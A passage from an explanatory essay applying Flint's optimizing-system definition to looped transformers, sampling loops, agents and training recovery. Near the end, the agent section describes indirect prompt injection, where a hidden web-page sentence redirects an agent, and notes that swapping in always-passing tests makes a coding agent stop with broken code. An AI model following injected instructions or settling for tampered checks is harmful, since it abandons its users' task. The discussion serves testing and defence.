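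During training, backpropagation computes how each weight contributed to the loss. Full backpropagation goes back through all the loops, so training can adjust the weights to suit a fixed schedule of loops. *Truncated backpropagation* goes back through only the last few loops and treats the state before them as given. Those last loops then have to produce a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which favours states that further loops do not change. The table shows results for models of about 100 million parameters run for 64 loops. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

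| Loops in training | Backpropagation through | Input injection | Perplexity at 5 loops | Perplexity at 64 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | All loops | Yes | 20.62 | 26.09 |
| Always 5 | Last 2 loops | Yes | 22.29 | 22.71 |
| Random, 5 on average | All loops | Yes | 21.15 | 20.94 |
| Always 5 | All loops | No | 39.85 | 9,349 |
| Always 5 | Last 2 loops | No | 1,046 | 37,860 |

Truncating backpropagation made the model stable but slightly less accurate at the depth it had trained for. Varying the number of loops also made the model stable, even with full backpropagation. Without injection, neither full nor truncated backpropagation produced a stable model. Truncation did worse in that case because the state was the only record of the prompt, and the last loops learned to overwrite it.

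Another test changes which keys and values a token attends to while it is still looping. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for attention to reuse. A looped model produces a new set at every loop. Storing only the last set saves memory, but each new token then attends to the final keys and values of earlier tokens from its first loop onwards. This makes little difference if the earlier tokens settle quickly and the new token recovers from a different start. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with five loops and full backpropagation, storing only the last set reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6% to 21.2%. In a model of the same size trained with random depths, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.6%.

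Huang and colleagues describe training at one depth with full backpropagation as failing to produce fixed points, but their strict convergence test suggests that it can produce them. In that test, the small model from the first row of the table settled completely on 206 of the 304 texts, typically after about 150 loops. That model does have fixed points, but its predictions are worse at 64 loops than at five, so it passes through good predictions before settling on worse ones.

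### Solving for the fixed point directly

If only the endpoint matters, a model could skip the loops and solve F(z; x) = z as an equation. Labovich and other recent authors trace this idea to the *deep equilibrium models* that Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, which define a network's output as the fixed point of a repeated layer. Training them requires only the slope at the fixed point, however many steps the solver took. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found that looped networks get worse when run for more steps than in training unless they receive the original input at every step. The same year, Anil and colleagues studied *path independence*, the property of reaching a fixed point that depends on the input but not on the starting state. They found that it predicted success on problems harder than those in training. Path independence is very close to a basin of attraction in Flint's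 sense.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, applied the approach to language models. In their *Attractor Models*, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller module T then refines it until it finds a y with

T(y, y₀) = y

The solver combines several recent estimates to advance faster than it would by repeating T, and it stops when applying T again would hardly change y. Within the allowed number of steps, 99.7% of tokens converged when the module received y₀ at every step, compared with 12.4% when it received y₀ only as a starting point.

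A solver's convergence is weaker evidence of an attractor than a loop's convergence, because a solver can also find fixed points that repel. For example, the rule z → 3 − 2z has a fixed point at 1. Repeating the rule from 1.1 gives 0.8, 1.4 and 0.2, each further from 1 than the last, but a solver finds 1 immediately. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that their training discourages unstable fixed points, because the exact formula for the gradient contains a factor that becomes unmanageable as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. However, they trained their language models with an approximation that omits this factor. Even the exact formula would not rule out the example above, because its eigenvalue is −2, which is far from 1.

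When the starting point was the transformer's proposal, 99.7% of tokens converged, compared with 78.9% from random noise and 71.3% from zero. Each figure comes from a model trained with that kind of start, so the comparison shows which design trains best and does not measure any one model's basin of attraction.

During training, the proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the models predicted text almost as well without the solver. This can save computation, but it makes ordinary runs less informative about optimization. The state starts near where it will end, like the water in Flint's bottle, so only a disturbance could show whether it would come back.

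### The basin, recovery and the target

If someone replaces all of a model's vectors midway through the prompt about France with those from the prompt about Japan, a standard transformer can no longer answer the question about France. A looped model with input injection can in principle still answer it, because it receives the France prompt again at the next loop. Starting the France run from the settled state of the Japan prompt would therefore be a severe but fair test of the basin of attraction.

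The closest existing evidence comes from comparing runs that started from separately drawn random states. As part of their strict test, Huang and colleagues computed the last token's final state in two ways. In one run, all the tokens looped together. In the other, the earlier tokens looped alone until they settled, then stayed fixed while the last token looped. Wherever both runs settled, the results differed by less than two parts in a million. The model also passed the test when the last token started from zero.

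For those texts, the basin contains states that have nothing to do with the prompt. But the result excludes the one-third of texts that failed to settle. Random vectors with thousands of entries also have nearly the same length, so they sample only a thin shell of the configuration space, which may not include the states most likely to mislead the model.

The input sets the target, so an error in the input moves it. For a single token, the input includes what it reads from earlier tokens. If each loop shrinks differences in the token's own state by a factor κ or better, and an error of size η in what it reads can change one loop's result by at most βη, then Huang and colleagues' analysis limits the shift of the fixed point to

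βη / (1 − κ)

Network A has κ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, so an error of 0.5 in c can move the fixed point by as much as 0.5, and it does. In the model always trained with five loops, freezing the earlier tokens after five loops instead of letting them settle changed the last token's final state by a median of 27% of its length. In the model trained with random depths, the change was 3.3%. The core can therefore correct an error in its own state, but not an error in the prelude's output, because that moves the fixed point, or an error in the coda, which runs after the last loop.

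Recovery may also take many loops. Zhang, Hu and colleagues show this in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), using small models trained on chains of operations. In one task, each token represents a reordering of four objects, and the model has to give the combined effect of all the reorderings up to each position. The models solved the sequence from left to right, at a roughly constant number of positions per loop. Models trained with as many loops as tokens advanced exactly one position per loop. When the researchers replaced the state at one position partway through, the damage spread to later positions at the same speed as the model solved the sequence.

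Once the front has reached the end, the state barely changes, so someone who studies only the last loops will miss the computation. In another set of 50 models, skipping a single loop never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, whether or not the model handled longer sequences well. Zhang and colleagues also found that path independence did not predict which of their models handled longer sequences well, although it did in the study by Anil and colleagues.

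### When the fixed point is not the answer

In small looped networks that solve puzzles, the state can move away from a correct answer or get stuck at an incorrect one. A program can check whether the answer is correct.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves 55% of the puzzles in a very hard Sudoku collection. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution. This held on the hard puzzles, but on easy ones with only one row missing, the model often found the solution in the first loops and then moved away from it. It stayed stable on these only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed on puzzles with a single empty cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the drift and raised accuracy on the hard collection to 59.9%. The solution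 therefore became an attractor for easy inputs only after the training data included such inputs.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' models also lost correct answers as they ran more loops. One group learned to add numbers modulo 60. On sequences of 32 numbers, these models gave the right running total at 75% of positions after 8 loops, but at 5% after 48.

The opposite failure is a *spurious fixed point*, which *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as a stable state that decodes to an incorrect solution. Ren and Liu found four patterns in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's runs on hard Sudokus. Some runs reached the solution almost immediately, while others stayed near one state for many loops and then jumped to the solution. Others wandered or oscillated without success, and the rest settled on a wrong grid. They interpret the misleading states as local optima, which are incorrect grids that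 have few rule violations and are better than their neighbours. The average error over many puzzles fell smoothly from loop to loop, but the error on a single puzzle typically stayed flat and then dropped to zero at once. An average can therefore suggest gradual refinement even when individual runs don't improve gradually.

In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such states are. They took the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller network of the same type, and either ran it for far more loops, added random disturbances to its state, or changed its input. To change the input, they wrote a guess into the puzzle or restated the puzzle in an equivalent form, then restarted the model. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when a program checked candidate answers and accepted any correct one.

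| Puzzle | Standard run | Many more loops | Random disturbances | Changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 95.9 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 95.9 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 99.1 |

On Sudoku, most of the failures just needed more loops. On the mazes, thousands of extra loops solved nothing new, and random disturbances led to a solution in fewer than one maze in a hundred. Shi and colleagues traced failures of this kind to runs that converge to incorrect attractors. Like the model that returns to "Lyon", such a network goes back to the same attractor after a disturbance. If the target is a path through the maze, this robustness keeps the network from reaching it.

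Changing the input helps because it changes F, and with F the fixed points themselves. Consider the update

new x = x + 0.1(x − x³ + a)

where a is the input. With a = 0, there are attracting fixed points at 1 and −1, where the slope of the update is 0.8, and a repelling one at 0, where it is 1.1. Starts between 0 and 3.3 lead to 1, and starts between −3.3 and 0 lead to −1. If 1 is the right answer, a run that has settled at −1 will survive any push smaller than 1 and stay wrong. With a = 0.5, the fixed point at −1 no longer exists, and neither does the barrier at 0. The only one left is at about 1.19, and a state that had been stuck at −1 moves there by itself. Shi and colleagues used computer-assisted proofs to confirm that the same thing can happen in trained networks for four-by-four Sudokus, where a continuous change in the input made an incorrect attracting fixed point disappear.

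## Does text generation in a loop behave as an optimizing system?

A looped transformer can settle at a fixed point within one forward pass because it applies the same rule repeatedly. The sampling loop applies the whole network repeatedly, so even a standard transformer, whose layers all differ, follows the same rule in every round. The weights stay fixed, and the state is the text so far plus any notes or files that the surrounding program keeps as memory.

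A simple chatbot program adds each new token to the end of the text and deletes nothing. The state grows with every round and never repeats, so it has no fixed point. Two runs also cannot merge once their texts differ. If someone changes "Paris" to "Lyon" in the third sentence, "Lyon" will still be there a thousand tokens later. In such a loop, recovery can only mean that the later text regains some property, such as its topic, its style or a correct final answer. If a program discards old text, two runs can reach exactly the same state once the parts that differed are gone.

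Picking a token can keep a small disturbance from changing the text. Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.3, and a disturbance to the residual stream changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. A program that always picks the most probable token writes "Paris" in both cases, though some trace of the disturbance may remain in the keys and values that the program stores for later tokens. If the disturbance had changed the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.46, the program would have written "Lyon", and the disturbance would have made a lasting difference to the text.

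Text generation in a loop can converge on the same sort of phrasing, tone or topic wherever it starts, and most of the experiments measure this kind of convergence. A loop can also converge on a solution that a person could check, such as a correct sum or a working program. Either can happen without the other.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence for 15 rounds, with each paraphrase replacing the last as the input. The models tended to alternate between two versions. In one run, GPT-4o-mini started from a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. It wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in the seventh round, "acts as a protection" in the eighth, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the ninth.

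To measure this, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each paraphrase into the one from two rounds earlier, and scaled the count to between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the average, so it is high when the text keeps returning to its wording from two rounds earlier. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. Paraphrases two rounds apart also resembled each other more than neighbouring ones did, which is better evidence of a cycle than a high score alone, because a model that repeated one sentence forever would score 1.

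The same pattern appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth. It also persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or switched between four models. This is more than Flint requires, since changing the prompt or the model changes the update rule and not just the state. However, the set-up favoured cycles because the model produced ten candidates in each round and the researchers passed on the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness. When they made the choice of tokens more random, the paraphrases differed more.

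For a single sentence, the basin of attraction would be the many ways of wording it, and the target set would be the two wordings the loop alternates between. The basin can't extend much further. If someone replaced the filibuster sentence with one about the weather, the loop would paraphrase the weather sentence, because the current sentence is its only record of where it started.

### Conversations between copies of one model

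Habits also emerge when two copies of a model talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with one copy in favour and the other against. A separate model converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. Ko and Geiping then subtracted the average vector for the topic, so the result reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about. Every conversation on a topic opened with the same neutral statement, but over the following turns the vectors for different models spread out into different regions.

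Ko and Geiping measured how well separated these regions were. Let W_A be the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their own centre. Their basin separation score is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model B, divided by W_A. It ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. They interpret any value above 1 as separation, but the algebra does not support this. If D is the distance between the two centres, the score equals

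1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

so it cannot fall below 1. Suppose two models both end half of their conversations at the point 1 and half at −1. Their regions coincide, yet each model scores 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. A low score does not prove that the regions overlap either, because in 384 dimensions two broad clouds of points can still be easy to tell apart along one direction. Other checks are more convincing. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions, and models still went to separate regions when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant".

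When two different models talked to each other, each tended to move towards the region where its partner ended up when talking to itself. Claude Haiku shifted other models strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily shifted. The end region therefore depends on both speakers, which fits Flint's rule of judging the whole system instead of one part. A model's tendency to end up in its own region is also only robust to a limited degree, since a partner that keeps disturbing the conversation can change where it ends up.

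The best-known example of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Anthropic let two copies of the model talk after open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". According to a passage that Nautilus reprinted, 90 to 100% of the conversations soon turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. Ko and Geiping report that such conversations then moved to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words. They apply the 90% figure to this whole progression, but in the reprinted passage it refers only to the turn to consciousness or the models' existence.

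Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about the finding, reports that the bliss state also appeared in conversations that began adversarially, so the basin of starting points seems wide. But varying the start is a weaker test here than in the square-root program, because no new conversation starts with the 29 turns of text that a conversation already contains at turn 30. Only an interruption at turn 30 can show whether the bliss state returns from there.

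In later Claude models, the end state changed from one version to the next, even though the loop was much the same. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations reached the bliss state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of emoji in roughly 57 to 66% of cases. In about 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview stayed coherent but kept returning to its inability to end the conversation.

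Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that such states grow from a slight bias. In a single reply the bias is almost impossible to notice, but in a conversation each reply builds on the last. Let s measure how spiritual a reply is, with 0 for neutral, and suppose that

new s = 0.9s + 0.2

The first reply scores 0.2, and the conversation approaches a score of 2. If someone lowers s by 1 partway through, about a third of the difference remains after ten replies, so the habit is an attractor. If each reply instead adds 0.2 regardless of the current tone (new s = s + 0.2), the conversation also drifts into mysticism and reaches 2 after ten replies. But it has no attractor, and lowering s by 1 leaves every later score 1 lower than it would have been. The proposed mechanism could work in either way, so it explains why the conversations drift but not whether they would return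 to mysticism after being disturbed.

### How much inserted text moves a loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, comes closest to carrying out Flint's test on the sampling loop. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, adding at most 120 tokens each time. At step 15, the program inserted a passage from late in a different run. Kaplanski varied the passage's length from 5 to 400 tokens, and later up to 3,000. A separate model turned the last 4,000 characters at each step into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorted the vectors into 12 groups, each of which counted as a basin.

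For each starting text, Kaplanski ran the loop twice without an insertion and once with one. The program draws tokens at random, so the second undisturbed run is needed to measure how often the outcome changes without an insertion. Two undisturbed runs from the same text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, so when a disturbed run ends in a different cluster, the insertion may not be the cause. The table shows how much the insertion added when the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 3,000 tokens.

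| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over undisturbed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points |

Inserting about 40 tokens was enough to raise the raw rate to half, but most of those pairs would have differed without the insertion. The content also mattered, since off-topic, encyclopedia-style text left the rate at 22 to 26%, no higher than for undisturbed pairs. Similarly, a forward pass tolerates random changes to the residual stream slightly better than meaningful ones.

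Under a stricter measure, a run counts only if it left its old cluster when the program inserted the passage and was still outside it at the end. Kaplanski calls this escape from the starting basin. The paper reports a rate of about 36% with 400 tokens and clipped memory, but its own counts give 28%. Of 200 runs, 69 jumped to a new cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of these were still in it, 24 had moved to another and 13 had returned to the old one, so 56 runs escaped.

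With the same model and starting texts, but with the loop keeping its full history, escape reached 50% at about 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80% from 1,500 tokens. The difference is that a clipped loop drops the inserted passage within 10 to 15 steps, while a loop with full history shows it to the model at every later step. Kaplanski continued some of these runs for another 50 steps, and the share still in the cluster the insertion had moved them to did not fall, so they were not just slow to return.

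The clipped loop recovers largely because it discards the inserted passage. This recovery still counts under Flint's definition, because the memory rule helps determine the next state. A loop with full history keeps the passage for the same reason a satellite keeps the effect of a push, which is that nothing removes it. Whether GPT-4o-mini is robust or fragile in a loop therefore depends on the memory rule.

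The escape rates have several weaknesses. Kaplanski's method examines 4,000 characters, but a passage of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long. Immediately after the insertion, the method therefore measures only the inserted passage, and a jump to a new cluster is almost automatic. Because about 96% of runs jumped with insertions of this length or longer, the escape rate for them mostly reflects where runs ended up. Some undisturbed runs would also have left their step-14 cluster by the end. A fair comparison needs the rate at which they do so, and the 34.7% figure for pairs is not that rate.

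The clusters are also partly a product of the method, because the algorithm divides the vectors into as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not natural boundaries exist. With 400 tokens and clipped memory, 16% of runs jumped to a new cluster and stayed there when there were 12 clusters, compared with 10% when there were four and 39.5% under a method that looks for dense regions. Kaplanski repeated some of the work on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but both are small and old by current standards, and larger models may differ in how well they stay on course.

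Kaplanski also tested loops in which each output replaces the previous text. When the program overwrote the text with the inserted passage, nearly all runs ended in a different cluster. When it instead showed the model the passage once and kept the model's output as the next state, 12 to 32% of runs did. Kaplanski attributes the near-total switching to the update rule, not to weak attractors. Under Flint's definition, however, overwriting the state is a fair test. The square-root program recovers even if someone overwrites its whole estimate, because its formula still contains the number 2. A paraphrasing loop fails the test because it has no such record outside its state.

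### Tiny differences in a chain of thought

Kaplanski's insertions were at least a few words long. *Chaos in reason* made much smaller disturbances and followed their effects through whole texts. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. The paper added tiny random amounts to the prompt's vectors and always selected the most probable token, so any difference between two runs came from the disturbance.

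In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began by writing identical text. The difference between their internal states could shrink during this phase, so an observer who stopped there would have reported a recovery. Once one token differed, the texts quickly separated until they were about as far apart as they could get, because every later token depended on it. The researchers interpret this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds. But the separation came in jumps, and smooth exponential curves generally fitted it poorly.

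Memory mattered here as well. The researchers restricted attention to a window of recent tokens and varied its size.

| Tokens within reach of attention | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| Only the current token | They never diverged, because nothing could carry the disturbance forward |
| Very few | They diverged almost at once |
| An intermediate number | They never diverged in the time allowed, because identical new tokens filled the window and the disturbed prompt dropped out of it |
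| Many | They diverged after a delay, because the disturbed prompt stayed within reach |

The intermediate window works like Kaplanski's clipped memory. Once both runs see only identical text, the difference between them has gone.

These results count against an attractor if the target is a particular text, but they leave open whether a task's solution could be an attractor. Two chains of thought may solve an equation by different methods and reach the same number, much as a pruned tree may grow into a different shape and still reach full size. *Chaos in reason* compared the runs' internal states and wording, which can differ greatly even if both answers are right.

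### Wrong answers that are hard to leave

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, 61 prompts such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones. The right and wrong runs for a prompt start from the same internal state and diverge only when the program draws different tokens, so comparing them is a clean way to study how a run settles on an answer.

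Akarlar then swapped internal states between runs with right and wrong answers. The study replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from a run of the other kind, let the model continue, and checked the new answer. At the most effective layer for each direction, a vector from a wrong run made 87.5% of right answers wrong, while one from a right run corrected only 33.3% of wrong answers. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

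The comparison lacks a necessary control, because the study inserted irrelevant vectors only into wrong runs. When Akarlar resampled the same prompts without any intervention, only 10.4% of the answers were right. A disturbance that merely restarted the choice would therefore spoil most right answers and repair few wrong ones. To show a real asymmetry, the study would also need to insert irrelevant vectors into right runs and count how many still ended right.

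The paper also has too few trials to support some of its more detailed claims. Akarlar reports that replacing the vector at layer 20 for four tokens in a row repaired 33.3% of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for a single token, and takes this to mean that escape requires sustained pressure. But each figure comes from 24 trials, and elsewhere the paper gives 29.2% and 33.3% for what appears to be the same single-token replacement at layer 20. The single-token rate therefore varies within the paper by as much as the reported difference between one token and four.

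The study does support the idea that a run's direction can be set very early. The predictions of right and wrong runs typically diverged at the first generated token. If the program samples "Lyon" as the answer to a question about the capital of France, a fluent continuation will treat Lyon as the capital, and that text makes a return to Paris less likely.

### Recovering a solution

A model that writes out its reasoning has another way to recover from an error. The wrong line stays in the text, but the model can write that it was wrong and redo the step, so that later lines build on the correction. Whether the loop has an attractor at the solution depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often it corrects them.

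A simple calculation shows how the two rates combine. Let p be the chance that a new line introduces an error into a sound calculation, and q the chance that a new line repairs an existing error. In the long run, the share of calculations that are sound at any moment is

q / (p + q)

If someone inserts an error into some calculations and leaves others alone, the difference between the two groups shrinks with each line to 1 − p − q times its previous size.

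| Chance of a new error per line (p) | Chance of a repair per line (q) | Sound calculations in the long run | Effect of an inserted error left after 10 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 91% | 8% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 8% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 82% |

In the first row, the loop behaves like a noisy optimizing system with the solution as its target. In the second, the effect of the inserted error fades just as fast, but only because the undisturbed runs go wrong too. An experimenter who compared disturbed and undisturbed runs without checking the answers would report the same robustness in both rows. In the third row, the loop never repairs an error. The effect of the insertion still fades a little because the undisturbed runs also make errors, and only 13% of them are still correct after 100 lines.

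A model that reads its own work may still have a low repair rate. Kaplanski cites studies in which models revised their own answers over several rounds and sometimes made them worse. The same model writes and checks the answer, so the misconception that caused an error may also affect the check. Kaplanski also warns that stability in the cluster measurements does not indicate correctness, because a false claim can be as stable in a loop as a true one.

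An experiment on corrupted reasoning should therefore record how often the final answer is right with and without the corruption, and let the model continue long enough to find the error. It should also compare errors that contradict the prompt with errors that do not. Suppose a problem states that a train leaves at 9:00. If someone changes this to 10:00 only in the model's reasoning, the prompt, which plays the part of c in Network A, still contains the correct time. If someone changes the prompt as well, the model cannot recover the correct time, and even a perfect calculation will reach the wrong answer.

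### Files and machines as part of the state

When a language model works as an agent, its actions change things outside the text. It may edit files, fill in forms on websites or start programs on other machines. The configuration space then includes the states of those files, websites and machines, and the target set is defined over them too. If the task is to repair a program, the target set consists of the disk states in which the program works, regardless of what the agent has written about it.

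Flint's robot and ball in a valley form the same kind of system. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, and the configuration space includes the valley, the ball and the robot.

An agent adds this kind of robustness only if it checks the current state of its surroundings. Suppose two agents have to rename a function in eight files. Agent P lists the eight files at the start and edits them in order. Agent S searches the disk for the old name, edits the first file it finds, and searches again until no file contains the old name. If nobody interferes, both finish with the same result. But suppose a colleague restores the old version of the second file after the fifth edit. Agent P edits the remaining three files and stops with one file wrong. Agent S finds the old name again and re-edits the second file.

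P and S differ in the same way as Networks B and A, because only S calculates its next step from the current state. The search gives Agent S fresh information about the error from a source that does not share the model's beliefs, which a model revising its own prose lacks. A compiler or a set of tests can also provide this information. However, if the colleague restores the file after Agent S has stopped, nothing repairs it.

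Clipping the text helped Kaplanski's loops return to their old clusters, but by steps 25 to 30 it had also removed the starting prompt, which for an agent contains the task. Without the task, an agent cannot recover the target, however well it observes the disk. One remedy is to pin the task, so that the program includes it in every round while older messages drop out. Input injection similarly gives a looped transformer its original input again at every iteration. Kaplanski mentions pinned requirements as one of the memory rules used in coding agents.

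The robot also adds new ways for the system to fail. A tiny change to its code can break it or reverse its goal, so that it pushes the ball to the highest point, whereas moving the ball does neither. A language-model agent is less clearly separated from the surroundings it works on, because it reads files and web pages as text in the same stream as its instructions. A small change to those surroundings can therefore change its goal. For example, a sentence hidden on a web page can give the agent a new task, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*.

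Tests of such attacks often measure only whether the agent obeys the hidden instruction straight away. Kaplanski points out that an agent might obey briefly and then return to its task, or might stay diverted for the rest of the run. A researcher can tell these cases apart with the same experimental design, by running the agent for many rounds, twice undisturbed and once with a changed file or web page, and comparing the results. For coding agents, Kaplanski suggests replacing the text clusters with measures relevant to the work, such as which tests pass and which files the agent has changed.

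The researcher also has to check whether the system reached its target, using a measurement that the disturbance did not affect. A reader of Flint's essay noted that tampering with a heating system's thermometer can redirect the system just as turning the dial can. If the thermometer reads two degrees too low, the system keeps the room two degrees too warm, as robustly as before. A coding agent that works until its tests pass has the same weakness. If someone replaces the tests with ones that always pass, the agent stops at once, even though the program is still broken. Whether an agent that reaches its target prefers the resulting state of the world is a separate question.

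## Is the training process an optimizing system, and does that make the trained network one?

Unlike forward passes and the sampling loop, training changes the weights. It uses gradient descent, the procedure in Flint's square-root example. Flint also analysed a more general case, a computer running gradient descent on a convex function, which has a single valley. The target set contains the physical states of the computer in which the memory cells for the current estimate hold the location of the function's lowest point. The basin of attraction contains all states in which a working computer is running the program.

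Flint counts the whole computer as the system. The same applies to training, because a network's weights move towards a low loss only while a program computes gradients and uses them to update the weights.

### The state and the target of training

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one step of training as

new θ = θ − ηP∇L(θ; B)

Here B is the batch of text for this step, and P rescales the slope separately for each weight. Unlike the square-root program's rule, this one changes with each batch, and developers usually lower the step size η towards the end of training. The state therefore has to include the position in the schedule as well as the weights.

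It also has to include the optimizer's records. Adam, a common training method, keeps a running average v of each weight's squared slope and divides the learning rate η by √v, giving an effective step size s = η/√v. In a direction with curvature λ, each update multiplies the distance to the bottom of the valley by 1 − sλ, so the distance shrinks only if sλ is between 0 and 2. Suppose λ is 100, η is 0.001 and √v is 0.1. Then s is 0.01, and one update reaches the bottom. If the slopes stay tiny long enough for √v to fall to 0.04, s rises to 0.025, and each update multiplies the distance by −1.5. The weights then overshoot further with each update until the steeper slopes raise v again.

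*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in transformers. Before each of seven sudden jumps in the loss, v for some weights had been shrinking by about 0.1% per step, the fastest rate Adam's settings allowed. At that rate, the fall in the example takes about 1,830 steps. Two computers with identical weights can therefore behave differently over the next few steps if their running averages differ.

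Even without such jumps, the weights may never stop changing. When gradient descent uses all the data at every step, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays near it while the loss falls unevenly. In a small transformer that Farid trained this way, the loss rose slightly on one step and fell slightly on the next.

This is why the target set is all weights whose loss is below a stated value, rather than a single point. It is tiny compared with the set of all possible weights. A network with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8. The basin is much broader than the target set. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained a model with 60 million parameters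 from ten random starts. After 1,000 steps the loss was 4.30, with a spread of 0.006.

### Recovery from spikes, faults and lost layers

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, calculated how much a disturbance can delay training. Suppose each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most c, the run starts at distance d, and a disturbance of size δ occurs at step T. The number of extra steps is at most

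log(1 + δ / (cᵀd)) / log(1/c)

If c is 0.99 and d is 1, the remaining distance after 500 steps is 0.0066. A disturbance of 0.01 then adds at most 92 steps. The result assumes that every step moves the weights closer to one particular solution. Qiao and colleagues note that when the loss has several valleys, a large disturbance can move the run into a different valley, in which case the formula no longer applies.

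Large training runs provide informal evidence on whether training recovers from disturbances, because their loss sometimes jumps without warning. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological data and language, reports that the loss returned to its previous course within a few steps of every spike, without intervention. Validation loss was about the same before and after. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes these narrow spikes from wide ones, which last longer and can push test results close to random guessing.

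Developers often intervene when a spike is wide. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had about 20 spikes during training. Each time, the team went back to a copy of the model from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the text that had set off the spike. In *K2-V2* (2025), developers rolled the model back only for wide spikes, and the 375-billion-parameter run in *K2-Horizon* (2026) also needed restarts and rollbacks. The system that recovers in these cases has a larger basin than gradient descent alone, because it includes the saved copies and the people or programs that restore them, just as Flint's house-building system includes the crew.

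Spikes often arise from training itself, so faulty hardware gives a better test of outside disturbance. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they sometimes calculated wrongly without reporting an error. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. In the worst case, the error in a single step's gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's length, but the pretraining loss curves from the faulty and healthy machines were almost identical.

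Recovery takes time, however. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reading-comprehension questions, some faulty machines produced spikes midway, but the models still ended with about 90% accuracy. On one machine the spike came near the end, and that model scored 0%, compared with 56% before any fine-tuning. Network A also recovered poorly when only two layers remained.

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults by flipping bits during matrix multiplications. Most flips barely affected the loss, and some produced small spikes that vanished at once. But flipping the most significant bit often produced NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so once it reaches the weights, further updates cannot remove it. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports another edge of the basin, where faults were frequent enough to make unprotected training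 diverge.

Training can also survive the loss of whole groups of layers. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) simulated the loss of machines holding several consecutive layers. They replaced the missing weights with a weighted average of the neighbouring groups' weights and continued training. This worked for models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, although each failure slowed progress. The first and last groups have only one neighbour and do specialised work, so the researchers had to train their neighbours in advance to stand in for them. Averaging returns the network to the basin of attraction without recovering the lost weights, and gradient descent then moves it back towards the target.

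### Returning to a low loss with a different network

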